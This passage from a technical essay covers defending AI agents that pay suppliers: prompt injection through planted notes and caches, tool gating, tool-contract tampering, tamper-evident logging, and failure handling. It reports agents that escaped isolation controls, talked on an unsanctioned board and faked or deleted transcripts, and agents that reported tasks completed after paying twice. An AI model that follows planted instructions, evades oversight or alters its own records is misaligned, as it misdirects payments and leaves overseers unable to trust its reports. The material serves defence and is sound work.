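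Low attack success rates on standard tests may partly reflect the limits of those tests. OpenAI says in its *GPT-Red* (2026) announcement that its latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker to find further weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security company (not the filter of the same name), has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses.

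The closest match to the supplier note comes from Reco, another security company, which put an instruction in a note in a sales record and gave the record to an agent running Claude Fable. The system prompt told the model to treat record fields as passive data and never follow instructions in them. The model still followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. One example can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a clear rule in the system prompt isn't enough to prevent this.

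A malicious note in a cache repeats the attack in every session that reads it, although always with the same wording. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, so the attempts weren't independent, but repetition still helped the attacker a great deal.

All these tests measure whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it believes a planted fact such as Harlow's supposed new account.

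### Fixed fields and a second source

Fixed fields can keep instructions out of a contract summary, and they can also keep the note away from the payments agent. A version of `get_supplier` for payments could return only the supplier's number, name, account number and payment terms. Staff who need the notes could read them through another tool.

Short free-text fields are not a safe substitute. In *Trojan Hippo*, an 80-character limit did not reduce the attack's 85% success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro when the agent edited its own memory list.

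A fixed field can still contain a false value. If the fraudster persuades a clerk to change the account field itself to 7720, the record will have the right format and the label `company`, so the company needs a second source to check the number against. Before each payment, the runtime can compare the account number with the one it last paid for that supplier. If the numbers differ, or the supplier is new, the runtime holds the payment until an employee phones the supplier.

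The second source has to be independent of the first. The employee should take Harlow's phone number from the original signed contract, because the fraudster may have changed the number in the current record too. For the same reason, a reporting system that copies its data from the supplier database can't confirm that the database is correct.

*CausalArmor* (2026), a paper on a filter for injected instructions, also recommends asking the user to confirm high-risk actions, along with limited tool permissions, monitoring and rate limits. The payment software should itself record the user's confirmation instead of relying on the model's judgment that the user gave it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A planted note could make such a claim, for example that staff had already confirmed the new account by telephone.

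### Hiding dangerous tools from a deceived agent

Another approach is to limit which tools the model can call, accepting that planted text may deceive it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes one such method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Each tool has a contract, a structured description of its preconditions, outputs, risk level and required authorization. For example, `transfer_funds` is high-risk and requires the fact `payment_confirmed`, which a separate tool, `confirm_payment`, establishes.

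Before each step, a program called the gate looks for the cheapest sequence of tools that would achieve the user's goal. The cost of a sequence *π* is

*score(π) = number of steps + λ × total risk*

A low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4, and the developer sets *λ*. With *λ* = 2, a single high-risk step adds 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 to the sequence's total, so the gate chooses four low-risk steps, which add 4, over one high-risk step. The gate then shows the model the next tool in the sequence only if that tool is low-risk or already has its authorization. Otherwise, it shows a tool that can obtain the authorization, or no tool if none exists.

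If *λ* is too low, the gate may select a dangerous shortcut and then withhold it, leaving the agent stuck. With *λ* = 0.5, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 89%.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction for which it could see the necessary tool:

| Tools the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 100% |
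| Every tool able to run at that point | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 25% |
| Tools shown by Risk-Aware Causal Gating, *λ* = 2 | 0% |

Seven real models gave the same results for the last two rows, as expected, because no model can call a tool that the runtime withholds. The 25% is just the share of test tasks that the researchers designed with a dangerous shortcut. The experiment confirms that the gate works as intended, but its results can't be used to predict how often attacks would succeed in real systems.

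The gate wouldn't by itself prevent a payment to 7720. The agent has a legitimate reason to pay Harlow, so `transfer_funds` eventually becomes visible, and the fraudster's note could still supply the wrong account. Iyer and Babu list false arguments to an authorized tool among the attacks their method doesn't stop. So the confirmation has to cover the exact account and amount, not just the fact that a payment is due.

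The authorization must also come from a trusted step, such as a click by the user. In tests, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 25% when injected text could set the authorization facts.

### The gate needs honest tool descriptions

Integrity checks can't make content truthful, but a gate that limits the damage from false content depends on them. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, a second paper by Iyer and Babu (2026), describes an attacker who changes a tool's contract without trying to deceive the model. The false contract lists a dangerous tool as ready to run immediately, able to achieve the user's goal in one step, and low-risk. The gate then selects that tool as the most efficient route to the goal and shows it to the agent.

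This worked for all eight high-risk tools in the test, and no value of *λ* from 0 to 100 prevented it in the scenario tested. Changing only the risk level or only the authorization requirement succeeded in at most 25% of cases, because the gate ignores a tool that isn't on the lowest-weight route. The fields describing what a tool requires and produces therefore need at least as much protection as the risk label.

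If a developer built the contracts from a cached list of tools that had no integrity tag, anyone who could write to the cache could change the fields that the gate reads.

Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, accepts a contract only from a trusted signer, compares its fields with a trusted reference copy, and discards any fact that a tool produces but did not declare. The researchers tried all 256 combinations of changes in their model against each of the eight tools. Attacks still succeeded on seven tools with only the first one or two checks, but on none of them with all three. The eighth tool was `transfer_funds`, which the agent could legitimately reach on its test task without an attack.

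ContractGuard offers no protection if an attacker can replace the reference copy. Its third check happens after the tool has run, so irreversible actions such as payments still need confirmation beforehand.

### Why signing is still useful

A company might reasonably ask why it should sign results at all if a fraudster can enter false data at the source. The answer depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Does a tag or signature stop them? | What else helps |
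|---|---|---|
| Someone who can write to Redis but has no signing or tagging key | Yes, with the checks on the request, expiry time and version | Limiting Redis permissions |
| Fraudster who enters a note on the supplier website | No | Fixed fields and restrictions on payments |
| Fraudster who persuades a clerk to change the account | No | Comparison with the last payment and a telephone call |
| Outsider who plants text in an email or web page | No | Restrictions on actions after the agent reads it |
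| Dishonest tool | No, but its signature identifies it | Limited permissions and a second source |
| Thief with a trusted private key | No, until verifiers learn that the key is revoked | A second source |

The attackers who remain can change only what the source lets them change. A fraudster with Harlow's website login can write in the notes field, but not in the account field. Without tags, someone with the Redis password could change both, along with any trust labels or tool descriptions stored in the cache. The rule that payments may use only account numbers labeled `company` would then be useless, because the attacker could put that label on 7720.

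## Keeping a log of tool results that shows tampering

Even a careful company's agent will sometimes pay the wrong account, and staff then need to know exactly what the agent read before the payment. Once the cached copy has expired, the runtime's log may be the only record left. Whoever caused the payment has a reason to change that log. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes, though it can't prevent them.

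### What to record for each call

The runtime logs cached results as well as fresh ones, so the two calls for supplier 4417 would produce these entries:

| Field | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 1 | 2 |
| Time | 10:00 | 10:20 |
| Tool and version | `get_supplier`, version 3 | `get_supplier`, version 3 |
| Arguments | `{"id":4417}` | `{"id":4417}` |
| Result | Hash of the record | Hash of the record |
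| Source | Fresh call | Cache |
| Original call | None | Entry 1 |
| Tag check | None needed | Passed |

The cached result is a copy, so both entries should contain the same result hash. If the hashes differ, someone changed the cached record between 10:00 and 10:20. Comparing them reveals the change even if the attacker stole the tagging key and gave the false record a valid tag, as long as the attacker can't also change the log.

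A later payment needs its own entry, because adding it to entry 2 would change that entry. The new entry should name the one that supplied the account number. This is easy if the runtime looks up the number itself. If the number came from the model's output, the runtime can't determine which text influenced it and has to list every tool result in the context.

The runtime should write the payment's log entry before it sends the money. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for agents, requires this for any action that moves money in a system that EU law classes as high-risk. A second entry then records the outcome. An entry written only afterwards can't show that the runtime checked anything beforehand, and a crash just after the payment could leave it with no entry.

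As with Harlow's contract, the company has to keep both the text of the record and its hash. Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and leaves developers to store them elsewhere. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) encrypt the full content of each event, store it separately and put only its hash in the log. An auditor receives decryption keys only for the events under investigation. The company can later destroy the content, for example to comply with privacy law, without changing the log. But it has to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch of events, because anyone with that key can derive each event's key again.

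A hash conceals long, unpredictable text, but not a supplier record in which only an eight-digit account number is unknown. Sharif's statement that nobody can recover the original data from a hash is therefore too broad. Someone with the log could hash all 100 million possible records and find the match within minutes. The runtime can prevent this by adding a random value to the record before hashing it. It should store that value with the cached copy so that the hashes in entries 1 and 2 still match.

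### A chain of three entries

A hash chain links the entries by storing in each one the hash of the entry before it. Suppose one of the contractor's employees has stolen the tagging key and, at 10:05, replaced the cached record with a correctly tagged one whose account ends in 7720. The agent reads it at 10:20 and pays that account. The log then looks like this, with account numbers in place of result hashes and short invented hashes in place of real ones, which have 64 characters:

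| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh call for supplier 4417, account 0193 | none | `a41c` |
| 2 | Cached copy of entry 1, account 7720 | `a41c` | `7be2` |
| 3 | Payment to 7720, based on entry 2 | `7be2` | `c90f` |

The employee now changes 7720 to 0193 in entry 2, which would make it look as though the model had invented the number it paid. The hash of entry 2 changes from `7be2` to `5d3e`. Entry 3 still contains `7be2`, so a program that checks the chain reports a break between entries 2 and 3.

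An employee who can write to the whole log can repair the break by putting `5d3e` into entry 3. Every link in the altered log is then correct, but the hash of entry 3 changes from `c90f` to `e618`. Recalculating the hashes needs no secret, and an ordinary computer could redo a million later entries in seconds. The only remaining evidence is the original final hash, `c90f`, which helps only if someone kept a copy, called an anchor, where the employee couldn't change it.

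Removing entries from the end is easier still. If the employee deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), a draft format for signed log entries, describes this as a limit of any chain without an outside anchor. The format adds an Ed25519 signature to every entry, so someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the private key can't forge entries. The contractor has the key, however, and can sign an edited history from any point onward.

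A chain also needs a single writer. If two runtime processes add entries at the same time, both entries may point to the same predecessor, and the chain forks even though no one has attacked it. Sahu therefore recommends a separate log for each signer.

### Replacing the key after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect the entries that a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. The machine tags each entry with a different key and erases the key immediately afterwards. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key. Leaving out the encryption that the full scheme also applies, entry *j* takes three steps:

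1. Extend the hash chain: *Y<sub>j</sub> = H(Y<sub>j−1</sub> ‖ entry<sub>j</sub>)*.
2. Tag the result with the current key: *Z<sub>j</sub> = HMAC(A<sub>j</sub>, Y<sub>j</sub>)*.
3. Compute the next key, *A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>)*, and erase *A<sub>j</sub>*.

Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. Suppose an outsider breaks into the runtime at 10:30, after the runtime has written three entries. The outsider finds only *A<sub>4</sub>* and would have to reverse the hash function to get *A<sub>3</sub>*. The outsider can change entry 2 and recompute *Y<sub>2</sub>* and *Y<sub>3</sub>*, but can't make valid tags for them. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first one, so it will find that the tags don't match.

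The outsider could delete entry 3 but could not write a replacement, because that would need *A<sub>3</sub>*. A log that stops early is also suspicious, since an intact log ends with a tagged closing entry. But the outsider has valid keys from entry 4 onward and can write anything there.

The scheme depends on the machine erasing every copy of its old keys. A backup or memory snapshot from 10:10 could still contain *A<sub>2</sub>*, which would let the outsider forge everything from entry 2 onward. A contractor who planned a fraud could keep a copy of the first key. The trusted machine can also forge entries, because it can derive the same keys.

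Schneier and Kelsey intended their method for machines that are often offline. If the logging machine has a reliable connection to the trusted machine, they advise sending each entry there immediately. The payments runtime is online whenever it runs, so sending entries immediately is usually simpler.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every later entry up to the anchor. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of eight entries, the runtime works as follows:

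1. Hash each entry to get *L<sub>1</sub>* to *L<sub>8</sub>*.
2. Hash neighboring pairs to get *N<sub>12</sub> = H(L<sub>1</sub> ‖ L<sub>2</sub>)*, then *N<sub>34</sub>*, *N<sub>56</sub>* and *N<sub>78</sub>* in the same way.
3. Hash those in pairs to get *N<sub>1234</sub>* and *N<sub>5678</sub>*.
4. Hash the last two together to get the root, *R = H(N<sub>1234</sub> ‖ N<sub>5678</sub>)*.

If anyone changes an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it up to the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. Suppose an auditor already has a trustworthy copy of *R* and wants to check entry 2. The contractor sends the entry with three hashes, *L<sub>1</sub>*, *N<sub>34</sub>* and *N<sub>5678</sub>*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *L<sub>2</sub>*, combines it with *L<sub>1</sub>* to get *N<sub>12</sub>*, combines that with *N<sub>34</sub>* to get *N<sub>1234</sub>*,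 and combines that with *N<sub>5678</sub>*. If the final hash equals *R*, the auditor knows that entry 2 is in the log exactly as the contractor presented it, without having seen the other seven entries.

A log of *n* entries needs at most *⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉* hashes per proof, where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the log adds only one hash:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size with SHA-256 |
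|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a prototype that proved an entry's place in a log of 80 million events with about 3 KB of data. A plain hash chain might need 800 MB to do the same. The 3 KB must include other data besides hashes.

Crosby and Wallach also showed how to prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor has the root from when the log had three entries and now receives the root for seven. The contractor sends five hashes: *N<sub>12</sub>*, *L<sub>3</sub>*, *L<sub>4</sub>*, *N<sub>56</sub>* and *L<sub>7</sub>*. The auditor uses the first two to recompute the old root, with blanks for the missing entries, and all five to recompute the new one. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

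The log reveals tampering only if somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach write that a log nobody audits is by definition not tamper-evident, and their design assumes at least one honest auditor.

### Where to keep the latest hash

An anchor also has to reveal forks, in which the log's operator keeps two versions that share a beginning and then differ. The contractor might show the payments company a log in which the agent read 0193, and show its own insurer one in which the agent read 7720. Each version is internally consistent, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. They have to compare their latest hashes or check a copy that both can see.

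The common anchors differ mainly in whom everyone has to trust:

| Anchor | Trusted party | Does it expose forks? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | Yes, if every reader checks the same storage | Audits inside one company |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Not by itself | Showing that a log existed by a certain time |
| Witnessed transparency log | The log's operator and its witnesses, who must not all collude | Yes, if everyone uses the same log | Companies that work together regularly |
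| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Yes, if readers know which account publishes the hashes | Disputes between parties with no agreed intermediary |

Write-once storage accepts new data but doesn't let anyone change or delete it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest something as simple as a writable CD or a paper printout, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Sharif recommends that someone other than the agent's operator run this storage, and that the two sides compare their copies hourly or daily.

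A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time. It doesn't check whether the same operator has already submitted a different version, so the contractor could get valid timestamps for both branches of a fork. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to timestamp entries in batches.

A transparency log publishes the hashes that companies submit to it. Outside parties, called witnesses, confirm that each new version of the log extends the previous one and then countersign it. A blockchain keeps the record on many independent computers, so no single company can rewrite it.

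Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the anchors they compare, only a public blockchain doesn't require the disputing parties to agree on an intermediary beforehand. A verifier must still know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the contractor's recorder, or the contractor could publish a second history from another account. The verifier also needs the log entries themselves, which the blockchain doesn't store.

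The payments company can use a simpler anchor for its dispute with the contractor. Every few minutes, the contractor sends the company a signed statement of the number of entries and the latest hash. If the contractor later presents a different history, the company can show the statement to an arbitrator, and the contractor can't deny having signed it. The contractor and the directory could also write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, as Schneier and Kelsey proposed for groups of machines. The interval between anchors matters in every case, because the contractor can still rewrite any entry it has not yet anchored.

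### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in a working system. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information about it:

- the action the model proposed
- the result of any policy check
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the data the agent had retrieved
- the versions of the software
- any other agent that requested the action

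The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and collects them into batches, normally of 100. Each batch *t* has a Merkle root *M<sub>t</sub>*, and the system chains these roots together:

*R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)*

It then publishes *R<sub>t</sub>* on a blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches its predecessor.

The researchers measured the cost by adding one layer at a time to a simulated agent's log of 10,000 events. They repeated this 30 times:

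| Version | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events | Size per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text logging | 20.3 µs | at least 30.7 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | at least 10.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | at least 76.8 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 µs | at least 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| With blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | at least 30 ms | 512 bytes |

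Compared with plain logging, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper says it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals. On 38 real events from five runs of a coding agent, it added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4. All of these times are negligible next to a web search that takes 700 milliseconds or more. The 30-millisecond delays occur once per batch, when the system prepares and signs a blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background.

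The researchers also tampered with the simulated log at ten positions, including the last two entries:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed edits to the final entry and its deletion, since no later entry contained its hash. Merkle batches caught these because the 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the system had already closed the final batch. In a live log, up to 99 of the newest events would still be in an open batch.

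The simulated attacker was also fairly weak. The chain detected changes to earlier entries only because the attacker did not recompute the later hashes. The contractor's employee, who can recompute every hash, would defeat both the chain and the Merkle batches if nobody had anchored the roots. The fork results are therefore the most relevant to the threat of a dishonest operator, and they depend entirely on the anchor.

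Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that relies on the Ethereum blockchain for its final record. On Ethereum itself it would cost $6,885. The researchers measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices, so the real cost would vary. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for undetected changes:

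| Batch size | Time between anchors at one event per second | Layer-2 cost | Ethereum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

An agent that calls one tool a minute would take 100 minutes to fill a batch of 100. The payments company should therefore close a batch after a fixed time even if it isn't full.

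In a last set of tests, the researchers planted failures in simulated logs and tried to find them. A text search of the plain log for the safety rule that had evaluated a destructive command returned 79 matches, one of them correct. A text search for delegated actions returned 13, again with one correct. Searching the structured fields returned only the correct entry each time.

This is a strong argument for structured fields but not for hashing, because the version with structured fields and no hashes did equally well. The researchers also planted the failures and wrote the searches for them, and they compared their system with plain text logging instead of an established audit product. For the payments company, the most useful search would probably be for every payment that relied on a particular supplier record, which takes one query if each payment's log entry identifies the record used.

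### Calls that never reach the log

A valid chain shows that nobody has removed or changed a recorded entry, but not that the runtime recorded everything. If a developer adds a tool that bypasses the recorder, or someone drops an entry before the recorder hashes it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the recorder doesn't aim for completeness. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on attested hardware, which would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built this.

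The payments company can reduce the gap by giving the tools' credentials only to the component that writes the log, so that a call by any other route fails. It can also compare the log with records that other parties keep. Every payment on the bank statement and every query in the supplier database's access log should have a matching entry. Receipts signed by the directory would allow the same check for fresh calls, but no outside record covers reads from the cache.

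Entries that an attacker writes after taking over the runtime are also unreliable. The attacker can pass one result, 7720, to the model and log another, 0193, and the recorder will chain and anchor the false entry like any other. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that anchoring shows that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time, not that it was true. Agents working in parallel may also anchor their records out of order, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.

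Agents sometimes try to change the record themselves. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal security tests and accessed the systems of other organizations, including Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. An agent should therefore have no write access to its own log, and the log shouldn't rely on the agent's account of which tools it called.

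PunkGo, a system Zhang (2026) built for agents on personal computers, doesn't meet the second condition. In *Right to History*, Zhang argues that people have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their machines. PunkGo keeps this record in a Merkle tree managed by a trusted program called the kernel. The agent, not the kernel, runs commands and reports the results, and the kernel checks only the format of the report. If an agent read 7720 and reported 0193, PunkGo would preserve the false report.

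The kernel also does not log actions that it rejects because the agent lacked permission or had used up its budget. Zhang argues that the budget limits repeated attempts to test the boundaries. But if an agent was refused ten times before it managed to change a supplier record, an investigator would want to see those refusals. Zhang describes logging them as a possible extension.

PunkGo is fast enough for one person's agents. Recording an action takes a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel can handle about 400 actions per second. In one test, Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, and the proof for that entry then failed against the original root. An administrator could defeat this check by stopping the kernel and rebuilding the whole tree. Zhang excludes that attacker from the design, which makes sense when the user is the administrator but would be a serious omission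 for a contractor's server. The kernel can export signed roots for someone else to keep, but it doesn't yet publish them.

### The IETF drafts

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is the closest of these proposals to a common log format. It is an individual submission to the IETF. The latest version is dated August 19, 2026, and expires on February 19, 2027. Its "Standards Track" label gives the status the author intends for it. The IETF's status page for the first version, dated March 29, listed no publication stream and no responsible area director, the official who would guide it through review. Sahu's draft is also an individual submission and lists several competing formats. Another IETF draft proposes an architecture for auditing agents that delegate work to each other.

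Agent Flight Recorder, PunkGo and Sharif's format differ in ways that matter to the payments company:

| | Agent Flight Recorder | PunkGo | *Agent Audit Trail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the entries | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | The kernel, from agents' reports | The agent or, preferably, a separate component |
| Links the entries | Hash chain and Merkle batches | Merkle tree | Hash chain |
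| Outside anchor | Blockchain | None yet | Optional timestamp authority |
| Refused actions | Recorded | Not recorded | Recorded with reasons |
| Time per entry | About 48 µs | 0.7–1.3 ms | About 2 ms with a signature |

Sharif's format has entries for a tool call and for the tool's response, each with a hash of the data. It has no standard field for a cache hit or the outcome of a tag check, so a cached supplier record would look like a fresh one. A developer can add these fields, and other software that follows the draft will preserve fields it doesn't recognize.

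The draft recommends a separate recording component for agents with stronger identity checks, on the grounds that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That doesn't follow if the contractor runs both the agent and the recorder, because the recorder is independent only if someone else controls it.

Sharif's method for deleting personal data also creates a weakness. The operator replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's position and the hash of the deleted contents. The next entry still refers to the old hash, and the checking program accepts the mismatch because the tombstone contains that hash. The contractor's employee could therefore replace entry 2 with a tombstone and give privacy law as the reason. The deletion would be visible, but the evidence about 7720 would be gone and the chain would still pass the check. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this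 by deleting separately stored content and leaving the log entry unchanged. With Sharif's format, the company should require a second person to approve each deletion and should log the approval as a new entry.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Zhang, Sharif and Sahu all cite the EU's AI Act as a reason for better agent logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, and Zhang notes that Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. But Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't prescribe blockchains or cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could meet the article's recording requirement with an ordinary event log.

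Sharif's August draft also gives an outdated deadline of August 2, 2026 for the high-risk duties. An amendment that took effect on July 27 had already postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The law firm VdA gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products or serving as their safety components.

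Paying suppliers' invoices isn't among those examples, so Article 12 probably doesn't cover the payments agent. If the company also used an agent to assess customers' credit, that agent would need event logs starting in December 2027, but the company could still choose whether to make them tamper-evident.

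## What to do when a check fails

When a tag check fails, the runtime has to decide within milliseconds what the agent does next. Staff then have to find out whether earlier reads did any damage. Suppose the payments runtime fetches the cached record for supplier 4417 at 10:20 and the tag doesn't match. It should take these steps:

1. Keep the entry out of the model's context.
2. Copy the stored bytes, the cache key, the time and the reason for the failure to a store that other Redis users can't change.
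3. Delete the entry from the cache, unless another process has replaced it in the meantime.
4. Log the failure and alert staff.
5. Run the tool again if repeating the call is safe, then tag and cache the new result.
6. If repeating the call isn't safe, or the tool doesn't answer, stop the task and tell an employee.

The system has to copy the cache entry that failed the check before calling the tool again, because the new result will overwrite the best evidence of what happened. The copy should stay as raw bytes, because an investigator who loads it with software like the unpatched LangGraph described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026) could run the attacker's code.

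### Removing the entry instead of marking it

Leaving an entry in place and marking it as invalid works only if the software checks the mark on every read. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement. Two of them, one with its built-in filter turned off, returned the outdated policy every time, although they had marked it as revoked. Agents then took the unsafe action it allowed in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. Telling the model to ignore superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37%, because nothing in the context showed which fact was superseded. Filtering out the marked records before the model read them reduced the rate to zero.

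Passing the entry to the model with a visible warning works better, but only with some models. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) simulated an office assistant that pays suppliers and planted 150 false items in the documents each model read. When the model could see that a memory was untrusted, the planted items caused a wrong action in 0% to 1% of cases for four models, 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. A company that relied on warnings would need to retest them whenever it changed models.

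### Refusing or continuing

If the supplier database is available, the agent can continue with a fresh record. A failed check is harder to handle when the database is down. Refusing to continue delays invoices, and an attacker who can corrupt the cache and overload the database could stop payments altogether. Continuing with the record that failed the check is worse, because the same attacker could then choose where the money goes.

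The runtime should hold any payment that depends on the missing record. An employee can still approve an urgent payment using the account number in the original signed contract. If the missing result was only background reading, the runtime can return a message that it is unavailable and let the model continue.

An expired entry with a valid tag is less dangerous than an entry with an invalid one, because the runtime wrote it. The company could accept expired exchange rates in a draft report during an outage, but not expired bank details in a payment. It should set these rules for each tool in advance and enforce them in the runtime, so that the decision isn't left to the model or a hurried employee.

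### Repeating a read and repeating a payment

Running `get_supplier` again takes one database query. Most reads are equally harmless, although some cost money or use up a quota. MCP lets a server describe its tools with hints, including whether a tool only reads data and whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, clients should assume neither is true unless the server marks it as true. They should also not rely on hints from untrusted servers, which could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The payments company should keep its own list of tools that are safe to repeat.

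A checkpoint can contain payments, although a result cache never should. If the runtime crashes just after sending a payment and finds on restarting that the checkpoint's tag is wrong, it can't use the checkpoint to determine whether it paid. A broken connection causes the same uncertainty. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses the response stream must send the call again as a new request with a new request ID, so the payment service can't use that ID to recognize a repeat.

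An agent that checks the account before paying again can still pay twice. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services that lost, delayed or repeated requests. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, six leading models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. Both requests then took effect. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

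The best remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. It is neither a cache key nor a cryptographic key. The service carries out at most one request with a given idempotency key and answers any repeat with the original outcome. When every service in Li's test accepted idempotency keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the idempotency key from the first request or changed it for the second, so the runtime, not the model, should create the key.

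*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) suggests this formula:

*k = hash(agent, type of action, contents of the request, time period)*

This is risky for payments. If the time period is an hour, a payment at 10:59 and its repeat at 11:01 get different idempotency keys. The contents also include the account number, so if the agent paid 7720 and the runtime then sent the corrected request for 0193, the service would treat it as a new payment and pay the invoice twice. An idempotency key based only on the company's name and the invoice number avoids both problems. The service would return the original outcome or, if it follows the rules Li modeled on the payment company Stripe, reject the repeat because its details had changed. An employee would then have to decide whether to pay again.

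If the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys, the runtime can only check and wait. Li tried this with delays from 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting an hour after the original request before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of cases. For a large payment, the company should wait for the bank to confirm what happened.

### When many entries fail at once

A cache also reduces the load on tools. If it answers a share *h* of requests, the tool handles only the other *1 − h*, so the tool's load rises by a factor of *1/(1 − h)* if every entry fails its check. Suppose the payments company makes 600 supplier lookups a minute and the cache answers 95% of them. The supplier database normally receives 30 queries a minute, but it would receive 600 if an attacker corrupted or deleted every entry.

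An ordinary bug caused a failure of this kind at GitHub on March 3, 2026. It made every user's entry in a settings cache expire, and the system recalculated and rewrote them all. At the peak, about 40% of requests to github.com failed (GitHub, 2026). GitHub later added a switch to turn the mechanism off and began moving the cache to a dedicated machine.

An outage at Facebook shows how automatic repair can make things worse (Facebook, 2010). Its software replaced invalid cached settings with fresh copies from a database. When someone changed the original to a value the software considered invalid, every client tried to fetch a new copy, and the databases received hundreds of thousands of queries a second. Clients also treated each database error as an invalid value and deleted the cached copy, which caused more queries. Engineers had to take the site offline to stop the queries.

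The payments runtime can limit the damage in several ways:

- It sends one query per supplier, even if forty sessions are waiting for the same record.
- It caps all repeat calls, for example at 60 a minute. Refilling the cache for 1,200 suppliers would then take 20 minutes.
- After an error, it waits longer before each new attempt and adds a random delay, so that the processes don't all retry together. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* opens with this advice.
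- It serves payments due today before reports. GitHub was testing a similar method in June, dropping low-priority database queries under stress on 5% of its real traffic.
- It treats a database error as an outage, never as a sign that a cached entry is invalid.

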